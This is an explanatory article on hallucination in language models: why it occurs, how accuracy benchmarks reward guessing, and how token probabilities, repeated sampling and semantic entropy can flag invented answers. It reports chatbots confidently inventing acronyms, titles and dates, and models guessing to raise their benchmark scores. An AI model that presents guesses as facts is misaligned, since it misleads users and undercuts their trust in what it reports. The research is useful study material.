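# Can an AI system check its own answers for invented content? Uncertainty signals, stated confidence and supervision

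## What does it mean for an AI system to check its own answers?

Large language models are computer programs that write text in reply to text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on them. They sometimes invent content, such as a court ruling that no court issued, a drug dose with no basis or a wrong date. Researchers call this hallucination. A self-checking system tries to catch hallucinations as it answers, before anyone has looked up the right answer, using only its own model and that model's behaviour. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Kang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this approach with methods that search the internet or use a second model.

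### How a model produces a sentence

A model builds text out of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the user's question and the answer so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, usually one of the most likely, appends it, and repeats the computation. The probability of the whole answer is the product of the chosen tokens' probabilities, so three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 make an answer with probability 0.36. Long answers score low merely because they are long, so researchers often use the geometric mean per token instead, which is about 0.71 here.

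These numbers measure how likely a piece of text is, and they reflect truth only to the extent that training has made true continuations more likely than false ones. According to *Hallucination to Truth* (2025), a review of fact-checking research, models absorb accurate, inaccurate and fictional statements alike, with no explicit mechanism for telling them apart. A model therefore produces facts and inventions by the same procedure, in the same grammar and tone. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three chatbots "What does PGGB stand for?" ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund on the New York Stock Exchange, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and a reader who saw only one of the replies could not have told this from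 its wording.

A low probability does not prove an error either, because the model has to divide its probability among different wordings of the same answer, such as "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris". Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* that token probabilities mix uncertainty about phrasing with uncertainty about the fact.

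### Hallucination and confabulation

A hallucination is a plausible but false or unsupported statement by a model. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives examples of two different kinds. The first is the sentence "The Parisian Tiger was hunted to extinction in 1885", about an animal that never existed. The second is a summary that says the US drug regulator rejected the first Ebola vaccine, when the article being summarised says the regulator approved it in 2019. Researchers call an invention like the tiger an extrinsic or factuality hallucination, and a contradiction of the supplied text an intrinsic or faithfulness hallucination. The two pairs of labels do not match exactly. For example, a summary that adds a true fact missing from the article is extrinsic under the older definition, even though it contains no false statement.

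This difference affects what a system can check for itself. The article on the Ebola vaccine is part of the model's input, so a check can compare the summary with it, but nothing in the conversation can settle whether there was a Parisian tiger. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) cites an argument that the two should be kept entirely separate because judging factuality requires an outside authority, while finding a mismatch with supplied evidence does not.

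Some writers prefer "confabulation" to "hallucination". NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), a guide from the US standards agency, uses the term for confidently presented false content, output that diverges from the input, and output that contradicts the model's earlier statements. Some commenters on the guide had objected that "hallucination" attributes human characteristics to software. Farquhar and colleagues use "confabulation" more narrowly, for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, that is, they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, a model given identical instructions to name the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gives the right protein variant and sometimes a neighbouring one. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes asking one model three times for Kalai's birthday,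 to be given only if known. The model gave dates in July, June and January, although the birthday is in autumn.

A popular misconception that a model repeats every time is also a hallucination, but it is not a confabulation in this narrow sense, and asking again will not expose it. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) uses yet another definition. It reserves "hallucination" for confident errors, so a wrong answer with an appropriate "I'm not sure" would not count. Hallucination rates from two papers may therefore measure different things.

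### Signal, statement and supervisor

Psychologists use the term metacognition for assessing and regulating one's own thinking, and they divide it into monitoring and control. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) applies this division to language models. The narrower task of catching invented content can usefully be divided into three parts.

The signal is a measurable quantity that tends to differ between right and wrong answers, such as token probabilities or the agreement between repeated answers to one question. The statement expresses the doubt in a form that someone outside the model can read. It may be a number ("70% sure"), a hedge such as "probably", or a plain "I don't know". The supervisor, which can be a software rule, a second program or a person, then lets the answer through, flags it, looks it up or holds it back.

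Kalai and colleagues tested a minimal example of all of this in their 2026 paper. The model answers a question twice, independently, and then judges whether the two answers are consistent. If they are, the user gets the first answer, and if not, the system abstains, or declines to answer. Agreement between the two answers is the signal, the model's verdict on their consistency is the statement, and the rule for when to abstain is the supervisor.

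Each part can fail while the others work. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, distinguish implicit confidence, which researchers compute from token probabilities, from explicit confidence, which the model writes out. They report that implicit confidence usually separates right answers from wrong ones better. Token probabilities can therefore show uncertainty that the text leaves out, and most users see only the text. The supervisor can also be missing. Liu and colleagues describe a clinical system that answers "I don't know" when key patient information is lacking, which sends the case to a clinician. If no clinician is there to receive it, the patient's question goes unanswered.

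### Measuring whether a check works

Here, confidence is a number from 0 to 1 meant as the probability that an answer is correct. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) notes that the standard measures need only two inputs per answer, a confidence and a judgement of whether the answer was right. Judging this requires an answer key, so all of these measures come from tests on questions with known answers.

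Calibration and discrimination both matter when a system states its confidence in an answer. Confidence is well calibrated when it matches accuracy, so that 70% of the answers given 70% confidence are correct. Discrimination is how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones. A hypothetical set of ten answers, six of them correct, shows how researchers measure both properties.

| Answer | Confidence | Correct? | Squared error |
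|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | yes | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.9 | yes | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.9 | yes | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.9 | no | 0.81 |
| 5 | 0.7 | yes | 0.09 |
| 6 | 0.7 | yes | 0.09 |
| 7 | 0.7 | no | 0.49 |
| 8 | 0.3 | yes | 0.49 |
| 9 | 0.3 | no | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.3 | no | 0.09 |

**Expected calibration error (ECE)** sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

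ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

At 0.9 confidence, the model is right on three of four answers, a gap of 0.15. At 0.7 it is right on two of three and at 0.3 on one of three, with gaps of about 0.03 each. The weighted average of these gaps, the ECE, is 0.08, where 0 would be perfect. The ECE depends on how the answers are binned. With all ten in a single bin, average confidence is 0.66 and accuracy is 0.60, so the ECE drops to 0.06 for the same answers. Ten answers are far too few for a real test, since no group of four can be right exactly 90% of the time.

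**The Brier score** is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (confidence − outcome)²

The last column of the table adds up to 2.18, so the score is 0.218, and lower is better. Answer 4, which was wrong at a confidence of 0.9, accounts for more than a third of the total. *EpiCaR* (2026) notes that the score breaks down into uncertainty, calibration and resolution. Uncertainty depends only on overall accuracy and is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.240 here. The calibration term adds 0.010 for miscalibration. Resolution measures how far accuracy in each confidence group departs from the overall 60%, and it subtracts 0.032, which brings the total back to 0.218.

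**AUROC** (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination. It is the probability that a random correct answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counting as half. Six correct and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. The three correct answers at 0.9 each have higher confidence than three of the wrong answers and tie with the fourth, which gives 10.5 points in total. The two correct answers at 0.7 add 5 points, and the one at 0.3 adds 1 point for two ties. The total is 16.5 out of 24, so the AUROC is 0.69, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

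**Coverage** is the share of questions the system answers when it abstains below a confidence threshold. At a threshold of 0.6, it answers seven of the ten questions and gets five right, so coverage is 70% and accuracy among the answers given rises from 60% to 71%. However, the user never sees answer 8, which is correct. At a threshold of 0.8, coverage falls to 40% and accuracy reaches 75%. *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (2026), a study of automated marking, instead sets the required accuracy and measures how much coverage remains. For a target of 80%, coverage in this example is zero, because answer 4 is wrong but is in the group with the highest confidence, so any threshold that removes it removes every other answer too.

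Accuracy among the answers given means little without coverage, the share of questions the model answers. A model that declined every question would never hallucinate, but it would be useless. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* maintains that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when uncertain. That is true, but abstaining helps only if the model is uncertain when its answer would be wrong.

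### The model that is always 60% sure

Yona and colleagues use a simple example to show how calibration differs from discrimination. A model gives every answer a confidence of 0.6, and 60% of its answers are correct. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone tell which answers are wrong. The same is true of a weather forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning in a town where it rains on three days in ten.

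Suppose the ten answers above all carried 0.6. Suppose, as an opposite case, that the correct ones carried 0.2 and the wrong ones 0.1.

| Measure | Confidences as in the table | 0.6 for every answer | 0.2 if correct, 0.1 if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE (lower is better) | 0.08 | 0 | 0.52 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.218 | 0.240 | 0.388 |
| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.69 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
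| Coverage at 75% accuracy or more | 40% | 0% | 60% |

ECE ranks the uninformative model first. The Brier score ranks it slightly below the original but well above the model in the last column, whose confidences perfectly separate correct answers from errors. A supervisor with test results could set that model's threshold at 0.15 and remove every error without losing a correct answer. It could also relabel the confidences to match accuracy. The uninformative model gives every answer a confidence of 0.6, so a supervisor can't use its confidences to tell which answers are wrong.

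Researchers disagree about whether calibration or discrimination deserves more weight. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful in deployment because it does not reflect what the confidence numbers mean, while Yona and colleagues want researchers to put discrimination first. The choice depends largely on who the supervisor is. Calibration matters a good deal for individual readers, because a person who sees "20% sure" beside a single answer will probably discard it, and in the last column that answer would be correct. Discrimination is essential for sorting answers into those to trust and those to check, and when it is weak, correct answers are lost along with the errors. Doubt expressed in words also needs to discriminate. The notice under many chat windows that the assistant can make mistakes is accurate, but it applies equally to every answer and so does not help readers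 tell which ones are wrong.

Even if confidence scores are very good, one in ten answers scored at 0.9 should be wrong, and the score doesn't show which ones. The signal also comes from the same model as the answer. Farquhar and colleagues say their method does not guarantee factuality, because it does not help where a model is systematically wrong. At most, self-checking can rank answers by risk so that a supervisor knows where to look first. Showing that a particular answer is true still requires a source, a calculation or an observation from outside the model.

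## Why do models invent things, and which questions lie beyond their training data?

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a large collection of text, which produces a base model. In post-training, developers turn the base model into an assistant that answers questions, follows instructions and, at least sometimes, admits that it doesn't know. According to Kalai and colleagues, pretraining creates a statistical pressure to invent content even if every sentence in the training text is true, and post-training does not fully remove that pressure, partly because the usual tests reward guessing.

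### Facts that follow no pattern

The argument about pretraining started with *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, in which Kalai and Vempala (2024) studied facts that nobody can work out from other facts. Their example is the report that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria for lunch last Tuesday. A phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna" is working well. But a program that writes whole sentences the same way will produce fluent reports of lunches that are nearly all false, because the meals a person did not eat far outnumber the one they did.

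To estimate the rate of such errors, Kalai and Vempala needed to know how many facts are missing from the training text. Nobody can count these facts directly, but Alan Turing found a way to estimate them. The chance that the next item will be new is roughly the share of items so far that have occurred exactly once. This works because a statement taken at random out of the collection is new to the remaining text only if it occurred once. The share of such statements therefore shows how often the next statement is likely to be new.

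Kalai and Vempala proved that a calibrated base model generates false statements of this kind at a rate not far below the once-seen share. Calibrated here means that statements the model produces with a given probability are, on average, equally frequent in real text. Descriptions of new lunches keep appearing in real text, so a model that matches it has to generate them too, without the information needed to get them right.

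The proof assumes that each document contains at most one such fact, that the training text is free of errors, that false candidates vastly outnumber true ones, and that no unseen fact is much more likely than the others. It also assumes that the world never changes and that the model generates text without being asked anything. It therefore leaves out the two features that matter most in a chatbot, answering questions and being able to decline to answer. Kalai and colleagues added both features in their 2025 paper and in the revised version that *Nature* published in April 2026.

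### Writing is harder than judging

The newer proof compares writing a valid statement with judging whether a given statement is valid. Imagine a test in which half the items are true statements from the training text and half are errors picked at random from all the plausible ones. Any language model can serve as the judge. One looks up the probability that the model assigns to each statement, and marks the statement as valid if that probability exceeds 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors. Kalai and colleagues proved that the model's error rate when writing is tied to its error rate as a judge:

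error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid responses. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to all statements above the threshold and their total probability in the training text.

As an example of the formula, suppose the training text never gives a certain person's birthday and the model must name a date. There are 365 possible dates, one right and 364 wrong, and a model with no information gives each a probability of 1/365. This is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the judge marks every date as an error. The judge is mistaken only about the true date, which makes up half the test, so the misclassification rate is 1/2. No date is above the threshold, so δ is 0. The formula therefore gives an error rate of at least 2 × 1/2 − 1/364, or 99.73%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365,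 which is also 99.73%.

The factor of two arises because a wrong statement above the threshold counts for only 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model generates it with a probability of more than 1/|E|. For true statements below the threshold, the proof relies on calibration, which requires the model to place as much total probability below the threshold as the training text does. The few true statements there can account for very little of that probability, so the rest goes to errors.

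Pretraining tends to keep δ small because it adjusts the model to raise the probability of the text it is trained on. If the model gave the statements above the threshold too much or too little total probability, scaling all their probabilities down or up would improve the fit, so training that has settled should have closed most of the gap.

The comparison with classifiers is useful because researchers already understand why they fail. Sometimes the data contain no pattern, as with birthdays, and sometimes the pattern exists but the model is badly suited to it. DeepSeek-V3, asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. The model processes the word as chunks such as "EEP" and "SEE", so it fails because the letters are not directly available to it, not because a fact was missing from the training text. DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out before answering,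 correctly answered 1.

### Birthdays that appear once

Suppose the training text contains 100 million statements of people's birthdays, and 20 million of these are the only mention of that person's birthday. The once-seen share is then 20%, so by Turing's estimate, about 20% of further birthday questions from the same source will concern people whose birthdays the training text never gives. The model has a 1-in-365 chance of guessing each of these birthdays correctly, so we should expect it to get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong.

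The word "about" covers several corrections. With N training examples, the full result, which holds with at least 99% probability, is:

error rate ≥ once-seen share − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

For a calibrated model and 100 million statements, the guaranteed minimum is 20% − 0.5% − 1.5%, or 18%. For one million statements it is only about 8%, because the statistical margin is much wider. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated learning method whose error rate would be at most 20.1% for 100 million statements, so the once-seen share is close to the lowest error rate a calibrated model can achieve.

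The learning method in Kalai and colleagues' proof memorises every birthday in the training text, including those that appear once, and errs only on people it has never encountered. The proof uses the once-seen birthdays to estimate how many such people there are. A real network also fails to retain some facts it has seen, which adds errors.

Filling the training text with examples of "I don't know" would not solve the problem. People write "I don't know" when they themselves don't know a date, regardless of whether it is in the model's training text, and a calibrated model reproduces how often they write it.

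The result depends on the strong assumptions that every answer is random and independent of the others, that each can be written in only one way, that the training text is true, and that users ask about people in the same proportions as they appear in that text. Less accurate training text or a different mix of questions would usually lead to more invented answers. Patterns in the answers would lead to fewer, because a model may learn them. Kalai and Vempala give the example of people who always eat the same lunch.

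Country capitals all appear many times in the training data, so the share seen only once is zero and the bound predicts no errors. The bound is also low for books and articles, whose titles recur in catalogues, CVs and reference lists, yet models are notorious for inventing references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database. The bound is therefore a minimum for one class of errors and a poor guide to the total.

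Experiments broadly support the link. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, trained very simple models, which predict each item from the one before it, on 10,000 film records. As the once-seen share rose from 0 to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose from about 0 to about 50%. It can rise only half as far as the once-seen share because the bound subtracts miscalibration, which also rose. Four small transformers, the type of network behind today's chatbots, showed the same trend on synthetic biographies.

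Miao and Kearns then deliberately made one of the transformers overconfident by repeating 5% of its training examples ten times late in training. Its false statements fell by roughly 40%, but its calibration worsened, as expected from the theory. In the two GPT-2 models, however, late repetition increased false statements, and only early repetition brought an improvement, of 8–10%. All these models are tiny by current standards. Kalai and Vempala themselves reviewed the paper for its journal.

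### Absent, rare, outdated and wrongly recorded facts

In the theory, a fact is either in the training text or not, and it never changes. Real questions can lie beyond reliable training data in four ways.

| Problem | Example question | What the training text contains |
|---|---|---|
| The fact is absent | What did Alexa Wilkins have for lunch last Tuesday? | Nothing |
| The fact is rare | What was the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation? | A few mentions |
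| The fact has changed | Who is the prime minister of the United Kingdom? | An answer that used to be right |
| The sources are wrong | Can astronauts see the Great Wall of China from the Moon? | Many repetitions of a myth, and some corrections |

The facts missing from training data include some that could not exist. Kalai and Vempala give the example of a sentence that opens "The 15 Elves of San Salami are named...". It has no true continuation, but text that begins this way normally goes on to list names. Writers seldom stop halfway to say they don't know, so a base model seldom does either.

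The dissertation question shows how models can invent answers about rare facts. The true title is "Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning", from Carnegie Mellon University in 2001. Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots, and each gave a different wrong title and a different wrong year. Two also named the wrong university. All three titles were plausible for a researcher in machine learning. Models seldom make this mistake about Einstein's dissertation, which many more texts mention.

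Facts change after a model's knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training text ends. *RealFactBench* (2025), a test of fact-checking ability, reports that GPT-4o judged 70% of claims from before 2024 correctly but only 49% of newer ones. The newer claims may also have been harder, since the two groups contain different claims. The cutoff dates that developers publish are approximate. According to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025), training text may extend a few months past the stated date, even when the model denies all knowledge of later events. Such a denial is therefore weak evidence about what the training text contained.

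The theory does not cover errors in the sources, since it assumes perfect training text. Kalai and colleagues classify these errors as "garbage in, garbage out" and note that post-training reduces some of them, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Famous myths are easier to correct because corrections are plentiful. A wrong construction date for a village church, copied from one website to the next, may have no correction anywhere, and a model is likely to repeat it consistently.

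### Why a model may call a true event fake

A knowledge cutoff can also lead a model to reject something true. *Detecting and Explaining Fake News Short Videos with Multimodal Content* (2026) describes a model that judged videos by their content alone. It flagged a genuine construction accident, in which a steel bar impaled someone, as fake because such an accident seemed highly improbable. Another video in the paper claimed that an asteroid had struck the Moon. It was correctly judged fake, partly because there were no credible reports of an event that would have been major news everywhere.

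The absence of reports is evidence against an event only if the training text covers the period when it supposedly happened. Suppose a startling claim has a 10% chance of being true, and the training text would mention a real event of that size 99% of the time. If the event supposedly happened before the cutoff and the text doesn't mention it, the chance that the claim is true drops to about 0.1%. If it supposedly happened after the cutoff, the text wouldn't mention it either way, so the chance should stay at 10%. A model that ignores this difference will dismiss real news with great confidence, especially when the news is dramatic.

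A model can sometimes tell the two situations apart when asked directly. In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026), researchers asked a model when each of 20 events took place, whether it had reliable knowledge of the event, and how confident it was on a scale from 1 to 5. It reported no reliable knowledge and a confidence of 1 for eight events, including the 2024 Paris Olympics, and reliable knowledge and a confidence of 4 for the other twelve.

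A model can still draw on older associations when asked about an event its training data doesn't cover. The researchers also checked whether the model had any basis for judging false claims about the eight unfamiliar events. It had none for 55–63% of the claims about the Olympics and three other events, but this share was only 17% for the 2024 World Economic Forum in Davos. Conspiracy stories about Davos had circulated long before the cutoff, so the training text contained plenty of related material even though it did not cover the meeting.

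### The known-name circuit

Post-training gives many models some ability to recognise questions they cannot answer. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), a study published by the AI company Anthropic, examines how this works inside the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers looked for features, patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts, and traced how they affect one another. They then strengthened or suppressed particular features to see whether the output changed as expected.

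When the researchers used the model as a plain text predictor, without the chat format, it continued "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". When a user asked the assistant which sport Batkin plays, it apologised and said that it could find no record of him. The difference came from a group of "can't answer" features, which seem to be active by default when a user asks the assistant something. Unfamiliar names strengthen them. A familiar name such as Michael Jordan activates "known entity" and "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" group, so the assistant answers "Basketball". Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, describes declining to answer as the default.

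The results of the interventions mostly fitted this account. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features for Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. When they suppressed the same features for Jordan, the model sometimes gave replies such as "Underspecified".

The circuit also makes mistakes without any intervention. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper he did not write. His name had activated some of the "known" features, though more weakly than Jordan's did, and this was apparently enough to switch off the default refusal. Suppressing those features strongly enough made the model decline. When asked about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher who co-wrote the study, the model declined without any features being suppressed.

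Familiarity with a name is therefore a rough substitute for knowing the answer. It works well for people the training text never mentions but badly for obscure facts about famous people. There is also no obvious reason it should catch an outdated or wrongly recorded fact about a familiar subject.

Lindsey and colleagues suspect that they have found only part of the mechanism. Their method gives satisfying results for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and the published examples are successes. Activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan, and many interventions had to be far stronger than the features' natural activity.

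Later studies of other models have reproduced the familiarity signal more reliably than its effect on refusal. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) reports that pushing a model's internal activity along a "familiarity" direction changes whether it refuses. Without this intervention, only one model family in the comparison, Gemma-4, ever abstained, doing so on 52–64% of answers about real athletes, writers and musicians. Models adapted to Polish carried a more finely graded familiarity signal but never abstained in 1,600 answers.

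*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) found an internal direction that separated invented places from real ones perfectly, but its effect on the output made refusal less likely. When asked for the capital of the non-existent Norlandia, the model put about 99% of its probability on starting its reply with "Nor", because its tendency to copy the name was much stronger than the detection signal. A model can therefore have an accurate internal signal that a name is invented without that signal having any useful effect on what it writes. Whether the signal leads to an "I don't know" depends on post-training, including what developers reward.

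### Why accuracy tests reward guessing

Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 30% chance of being right can expect 0.3 points from answering and zero from abstaining. Even guessing a birthday at random earns 1/365 of a point on average. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best choice under this kind of grading, whatever the test-taker believes about the answer. They compare models to students who fill in every blank on an exam because wrong answers lose no marks.

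Kalai and colleagues ran two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, and the results show how the grading distorts comparisons. The last two rows of the table are derived from their figures.

| | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 20.6% | 16.0% |
| Wrong | 76.8% | 20.8% |
| No answer | 2.6% | 63.2% |
| Correct among answers given | 21% | 43% |
| Points per 100 questions if each error costs one point | −56 | −5 |

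A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it made almost four times as many errors as GPT-5-mini. When both models were instructed to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%, so GPT-5-mini's lower accuracy in the ranking was not due to less knowledge. Both scores in the last row are negative, so a program that declined every question would have beaten both models under that rule.

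Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential tests and found that nine give no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth, WildBench, grades replies to real user requests on a scale of 1 to 10. Under its guidelines, "I don't know" would probably score 3 or 4 because it is unhelpful, while a fair reply containing hallucinations can score 5 or 6.

Such scores influence which techniques developers adopt. Kalai and colleagues tested a check that makes a model abstain if its two answers conflict. It reduced errors in all four leading models they tested, but it also reduced accuracy, in GPT-5's case from 49% to 42%. A team that cares mainly about its place in an accuracy ranking would leave the check out. Kalai and colleagues want the main tests to penalise errors and state the penalty in the question. Web search does not remove the incentive to guess, because a guess can still raise the score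 when the search finds nothing.

The argument shows that the incentive exists, but not how many hallucinations it causes. OpenAI concedes in its summary of the work by Kalai and colleagues that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. Developers can evidently resist the pressure, since OpenAI released GPT-5-mini, which left 63% of these questions unanswered, while the same rankings were in use.

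### Is invention inevitable?

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala warn against reading the title to mean that hallucination is inevitable. Their theorem applies to calibrated base models, so it doesn't apply to a model that gives up calibration. Even a model that declines every question, and so makes no errors, satisfies the formula. The training text answers most questions and this model answers none, which makes the miscalibration term δ very large.

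A slightly more useful example from Kalai and colleagues is a program that has a calculator and a fixed database of questions and answers, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. In the birthday example, a system that kept a list of everyone whose birthday it had seen could answer 80% of the questions, decline the other 20% and never be wrong. Giving up calibration in this sense only means that the system no longer imitates how often people supply an answer, and it need not make the system's stated confidence less honest.

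This successfully answers the claim of strict inevitability, but it is less reassuring about general-purpose assistants. Kalai and colleagues themselves cite theoretical work by Kleinberg and Mullainathan and by Kalavasis and colleagues showing that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training examples must either produce some invalid output or miss part of the valid range. Avoiding every error therefore means giving up breadth, and a program limited to a fixed list of questions gives up everything outside that list.

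A neural network also has no list of what was in its training data, so it has to estimate whether it can answer a question. Kalai and colleagues observe that this estimate can be easier for a weak model than for a strong one. A small model that knows no Māori can decline every question in Māori, while a model that has learned some of the language must judge each question separately. The Karpathy error arose from similar partial knowledge.

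Abstention can help more with some of the four kinds of unsupported claim than with others. When a fact is absent from the training data or rare in it, the model's probabilities often spread over many candidate answers, and a well-trained model could decline to answer when that happens. When a fact is outdated or wrongly recorded, the probabilities may not spread this way. Suppose thousands of articles name the same prime minister, who loses an election a week after the training text ends. A model that abstains only when its answers are uncertain will still name that person as prime minister.

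## Which measurable signals suggest that an answer is invented?

A model with no information about a person's birthday spreads its probability over many dates, so a user who asks three times may well get three different dates. Software can measure this spread without asking the model how reliable it is. The simplest method uses the probabilities of the tokens in the answer. Other methods repeat the question and compare the replies, ask several models, or examine the network's internal activity.

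### Token probabilities

Researchers usually work with the logarithm of an answer's probability, which is the sum of the logarithms of its token probabilities:

log-probability of the answer = Σ ln p(token | question and earlier tokens)

In the earlier example of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the log-probabilities sum to −1.02. Dividing by the number of tokens gives a length-averaged score of −0.34, which is the logarithm of the probabilities' geometric mean. Many papers instead report perplexity, the exponential of the negated average. Here it is 1.41, and a higher value means less confidence.

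Averaging assumes that long answers are no more uncertain than short ones. Farquhar and colleagues note that it has had some success in experiments but has little theoretical justification. Averaging can also hide an error. Suppose a sentence has 19 tokens with a probability of 0.99 and an invented year with a probability of 0.2. The geometric mean is 0.91, which looks safe. The lowest token probability would expose the year, but a rule based on it would also flag sentences in which the model was only choosing between two synonyms. Some methods that Kang and colleagues review therefore give more weight to the tokens that carry the answer.

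Token scores need only the answer the user has already received, so they add no cost or delay. Bouchard and Chauhan (2025) describe a toolkit of such scores in *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*. The main obstacle, they point out, is that many commercial services do not return token probabilities.

How well the scores work depends on the kind of error. Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026), in *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, computed the length-averaged score for three open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). The AUROC was 0.77 to 0.81 on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, it was 0.55 to 0.60, not far above chance. A possible explanation is that the training text repeats some myths often enough to make them the most probable answers.

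### Agreement among repeated answers

Software normally picks tokens partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At 0 the software always takes the most probable token, and at 1 it draws tokens in proportion to their probabilities. If a model assigns most of the probability to one answer, repeated runs will mostly agree.

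The simplest measure of agreement, which Bouchard and Chauhan call the exact match rate, is the share of extra answers identical to the original:

exact match rate = (number of extra answers that match) / (number of extra answers)

Suppose six of a model's ten answers name one city, three name a second city and one names a third. If the user received one of the six, five of the other nine answers match it, so the agreement rate is 0.56. The calculation needs only the text of the answers, so it works with any chatbot, but it counts "Paris" and "It's Paris" as different answers.

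A more tolerant measure uses an entailment model, which is trained to judge whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Bouchard and Chauhan average the probability of contradiction between the original answer and each extra answer, in both directions, and subtract the result from 1. This measure allows for different wording, but it can miss invented details that do not contradict each other. "She trained as a chemist" and "She grew up in Leeds" are compatible, so a model that invents a different detail each time can still score well.

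### Semantic entropy

Farquhar and colleagues published the best-known measure of agreement in *Nature* in 2024. It works in three steps:

1. The software asks the model the same question ten times at temperature 1.
2. It puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question. "Paris" implies very little by itself, but as an answer to "What is the capital of France?" it means the same as the full sentence. Each new answer goes into the first group it matches or starts a new one.
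3. It adds up the probabilities of the answers in each group, rescales the totals so that they sum to 1, and computes the entropy, a measure of spread:

semantic entropy = −Σ P(group) × ln P(group)

If token probabilities are not available, each group's share of the ten answers can stand in for its probability. Farquhar and colleagues found that this simpler version performs about as well. For groups of 6, 3 and 1, it gives

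−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats,

where a nat is the unit of entropy when one uses natural logarithms. Ten different answers would give the maximum, ln 10 or 2.30. To turn the result into a confidence between 0 and 1, Bouchard and Chauhan divide it by this maximum and subtract the ratio from 1, which gives 0.61 here.

Ten answers with the same meaning give an entropy of 0, whether they are right or wrong. A model that wrongly names a former prime minister all ten times scores the same as one that correctly names the capital of France. The entropy also describes the question rather than a particular answer, so in the example it is 0.90 whether a user received the majority answer or the one that came up only once.

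Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on six open models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and five question sets covering trivia, general knowledge, biology, Google searches and school mathematics. They used 400 questions from each set and withheld the reference passages supplied with some questions, because the models would otherwise have made too few errors to study. They then checked whether entropy predicted errors in a separate answer generated at low temperature.

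Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79 across the 30 combinations of model and question set, compared with 0.69 for entropy computed on wordings instead of meanings. The test counted every kind of error, including consistent errors that semantic entropy cannot detect, so the method should do better on confabulations alone.

In one example, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model was asked about the function of the protein STARD10. Its separate answers linked the protein to a growth-signalling pathway, the cell's skeleton, the exchange of genetic material and the breakdown of fats. The method correctly flagged the answer because entropy was high. In another example, the model was asked about the launch of BSkyB's digital television service and sometimes gave the full date, sometimes only the year. The software put these in different groups and wrongly flagged a correct answer.

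The main drawback is the amount of computation required. *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), which compares methods for models that process images as well as text, reports that semantic entropy with ten samples takes 11 times as much computation as a token-based score, and 6 times as much with five samples.

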